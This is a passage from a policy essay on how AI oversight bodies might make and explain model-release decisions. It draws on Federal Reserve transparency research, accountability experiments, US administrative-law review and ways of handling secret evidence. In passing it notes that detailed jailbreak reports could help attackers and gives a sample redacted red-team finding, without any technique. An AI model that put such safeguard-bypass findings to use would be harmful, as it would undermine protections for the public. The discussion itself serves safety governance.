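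Hansen and colleagues think the diligence mattered more. After 1993, the topics newcomers raised better predicted what the others, including Greenspan, talked about at the next meeting. This is reasonable evidence that colleagues found the newcomers worth listening to, but it doesn't show that interest rate decisions improved. The evidence of timidity is also weaker than it first appears. The rise in the chance of not dissenting is small, and when the team repeated their comparison using Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, the result was not statistically significant.

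*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses a statistical model of meetings from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how publicity affected the decisions themselves. It estimates that publicity reduced dissent but made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, although they became less accurate in booms. The main reason was that members suppressed their policy leanings to look competent and unbiased.

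That is reassuring for a central bank but much less so for an AI body. Iaryczower and colleagues judge the committee by assuming that the two possible errors are equally bad, which would mean a threshold of 50% in the release decision. With AI, people disagree about how bad each error is relative to the other, so a member who hides her 1% threshold to look impartial is concealing what the public most needs to know.

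Members can also move the real argument to informal meetings held beforehand. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, built a model in which experts who want to look able respond to published transcripts in this way. If some members miss the informal meeting, the group decides with less information than it would have had if the transcripts were secret. They found the Fed's records broadly consistent with this. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited the other governors' offices in the week before a meeting. But when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, who could most easily talk to him privately, their main results became stronger, so private talks probably don't explain the changes they found.

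### Accountability in experiments

Psychologists have studied the same problem with students in laboratories. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that the effect of telling people they will have to justify themselves depends on who will be asking, when people learn they will be asked, and what they will have to justify.

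People who know what their audience thinks tend to express views closer to the audience's. In one of Tetlock's experiments, students wrote down their thoughts on subjects such as capital punishment. Those who expected to explain themselves to a liberal gave more liberal answers, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Students who didn't know the listener's views thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections from several sides.

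In another experiment, students judged a murder case. Normally the evidence they read first influenced them too much. This bias disappeared if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they found out afterwards. By then they had made up their minds, and people who have already decided mostly look for arguments to defend their view.

People also decide better when they have to justify their process rather than their result. Those who expect others to judge them by results are more inclined to keep putting money into a failing project, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Those who expect questions about how they decided weigh the evidence more evenly.

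Accountability improves effort more reliably than judgment. In some studies, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant facts, apparently to avoid being accused of ignoring something. Most participants were students with little at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commissioners. But several of the effects were in the same direction as those at the Fed, where newcomers prepared more for a distant and varied readership and deferred more once the chairman had announced his view.

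These findings suggest some rules for an AI body:

- Members should learn before they see any test results that each of them will have to sign reasons.
- The chair should give her view last, so that nobody has a position to conform to.
- Members' first private estimates should stay private. If the body published them, members would defend them instead of revising them.
- Someone whose opinion members can't predict should question them first. The body could draw two reviewers by lot after each vote, from a list that includes both cautious and permissive people.
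- Reviewers should ask how members reached the decision, not whether the model later did harm.
- Votes and reasons should come out with the decision, while a record of the exploratory discussion comes out much later or never.

The Bank of England does something close to the last of these. After a review by Kevin Warsh, who had been a Federal Reserve governor, it publishes its committee's votes and minutes with each decision, and transcripts of the decision meeting eight years later. It doesn't publish transcripts of the earlier discussion, in which members try out ideas.

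The worst audience for a decision-maker is one whose views are known and who can punish disagreement. Since *Slaughter*, the president would be such an audience for the members of almost any American commission with power over AI developers. Signed reasons offer them some protection, because a member who changes her vote after a call from the White House has to invent an explanation and sign it.

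### Review by courts

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) lists recourse to courts among six ways of building distrust into oversight. The idea is that people can sensibly trust officials if somebody else is checking them. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the rule because manufacturers were choosing belts that drivers could easily detach. The justices held that the government had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

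A reviewing court asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem and the obvious alternatives, relied only on factors Congress allows, and connected the facts to its choice. The court judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. If an agency blocked a model, a court could ask why it ignored a developer's proof that weaker models do the same things, or why a stricter classifier wouldn't have been enough.

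The court could not easily say that a wrongful release is 4 times as bad as a wrongful restriction when the agency had said 99 times. Judges can check an agency's explanation against the record, but they have nothing to check its ratio against unless Congress has set one. In *State Farm*, Justice William Rehnquist wrote separately that an election is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider costs and benefits. The court later held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but needn't prove it better than the old one.

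Judges are also wary of technical questions. Caputo recalls Justice John Paul Stevens admitting to his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, which would include much of AI evaluation. This deference gives agencies a reason to present their value choices as scientific findings, as the law professor Wendy Wagner described in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). An AI agency could hide its threshold in a technical appendix about confidence intervals and win in court, and the public would learn less than if no court had been involved.

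The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from this review, so courts cannot consider whether the agency acted arbitrarily. The customer who sued over Fable 5 would therefore have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it reasoned badly.

### Whether review slows agencies down

Many administrative lawyers think court review has made agencies slow and timid, an effect they call ossification. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst gave the classic example in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). After courts overturned several of its rules in the 1970s, the federal highway safety agency largely stopped writing ambitious ones and turned to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend in court but probably saved fewer lives. Caputo describes how agencies, over time, write longer documents to protect themselves from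 lawsuits, and the public finds them harder to read.

Broader studies have found less damage. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) examined rules that the main federal appeals court for regulation sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies mostly achieved their aims anyway. Jason and Susan Yackee's *Is Federal Rule-making "Ossified"?* (2010) examined a large set of federal rules and found little sign that procedural requirements stopped agencies from acting or, in most cases, delayed them.

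Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Mashaw and Harfst studied one agency, which may have faced unusually unfavorable judges. The other studies could count only rules that agencies had started, so they would miss any rules that agencies never started for fear of a court. Jordan's result is also less reassuring for AI, because by the time an agency wins after two years of litigation, the model in dispute will be obsolete.

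This suggests using court review differently for the two kinds of decision. A general rule about baselines or thresholds can wait for a full review. An order against a particular model could take effect at once but lapse after, say, 30 days unless the agency has published its reasons and a court has looked at them. Judges would then have to read technical evidence quickly and would need their own expert staff.

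### When the evidence is secret

All of this assumes that a body can publish its reasons. People could use a report that explains a jailbreak in detail to carry it out, and attackers could exploit a list of dangers that nobody tested for. Other findings would reveal how a developer trains its models or builds its classifiers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration tests the company's models for nuclear risks, and that Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Withholding them is probably wise, but outsiders then can't tell whether the tests were any good.

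Secrecy also protects people from embarrassment. A developer can call a weak safeguard a trade secret, and an official can call a weak case classified. The best defence is to recognise that little of a release decision needs to be secret. Nearly all the sensitive material concerns p, the probability of danger. Attackers learn almost nothing from the ratio between the two errors, the harms that count or the rule for inconclusive tests, so a body can nearly always publish its value judgments in full. The threshold is a small exception, because if a body publishes a threshold of 5% and then restricts a model, attackers learn that the model's safeguards are worth attacking.

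For the rest, a body can use four devices, which let an outsider check different things.

| Device | What an outsider can check | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted reasons | the value premise, and consistency with earlier decisions | the hidden evidence, and that the redactions were necessary |
| Cleared reviewers | whether independent people who saw everything agree | the reviewers |
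| Delayed publication | eventually, nearly everything | the decision, while it still matters |
| Published dissents | whether members disagreed, and about what | which side read the evidence correctly |

Redaction works if the remaining text still contains an argument. An oversight body could publish something like "testers got past the safeguards in 6 of 300 attempts, with help that weaker models did not give, and we regard a wrongful release as 50 times worse than a wrongful restriction" without revealing any technique. "We restricted this model because of [redacted]" is useless. Redaction fails when the sensitive details are the main content, as with the H5N1 papers.

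Reviewers with security clearances can test officials' claims about secret programmes. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body of five members with clearances, examined the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, which officials had defended as vital. Without exposing any sources, the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Reviewers also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

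A similar arrangement can protect trade secrets. From 2010, staff vetted by the British government examined Huawei's source code at a centre that the Chinese company paid for. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only "limited assurance" about the security risks, and criticised Huawei's engineering without publishing the code. Telephone companies could act on that verdict without being able to check it.

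Delaying publication suits evidence that becomes less dangerous over time. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a jailbreak that no longer works on any model can be published safely, but a recipe for a pathogen never becomes safe to publish. Delayed publication doesn't help people who object to a decision now, though it may still improve the decision. The Fed's members changed how they prepared and spoke even though the transcripts would not be published for five years.

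Publishing dissents is the easiest way to show outsiders what a body disagreed about when the evidence is secret. Suppose a body votes four to one to restrict a model. If the dissenter writes that she accepts the secret evidence but thinks the threshold is too low, outsiders know that the argument is about values and can join in. If she writes that the evidence is weak, they know to demand a reviewer with security clearance. Two members of the privacy board published dissents from its view that the phone programme was illegal, so readers could compare the legal arguments without seeing classified material. Meta's Oversight Board includes minority views in its published decisions but usually doesn't name the members who hold them. Withholding names would also protect dissenting AI commissioners from a president who wanted to fire them.
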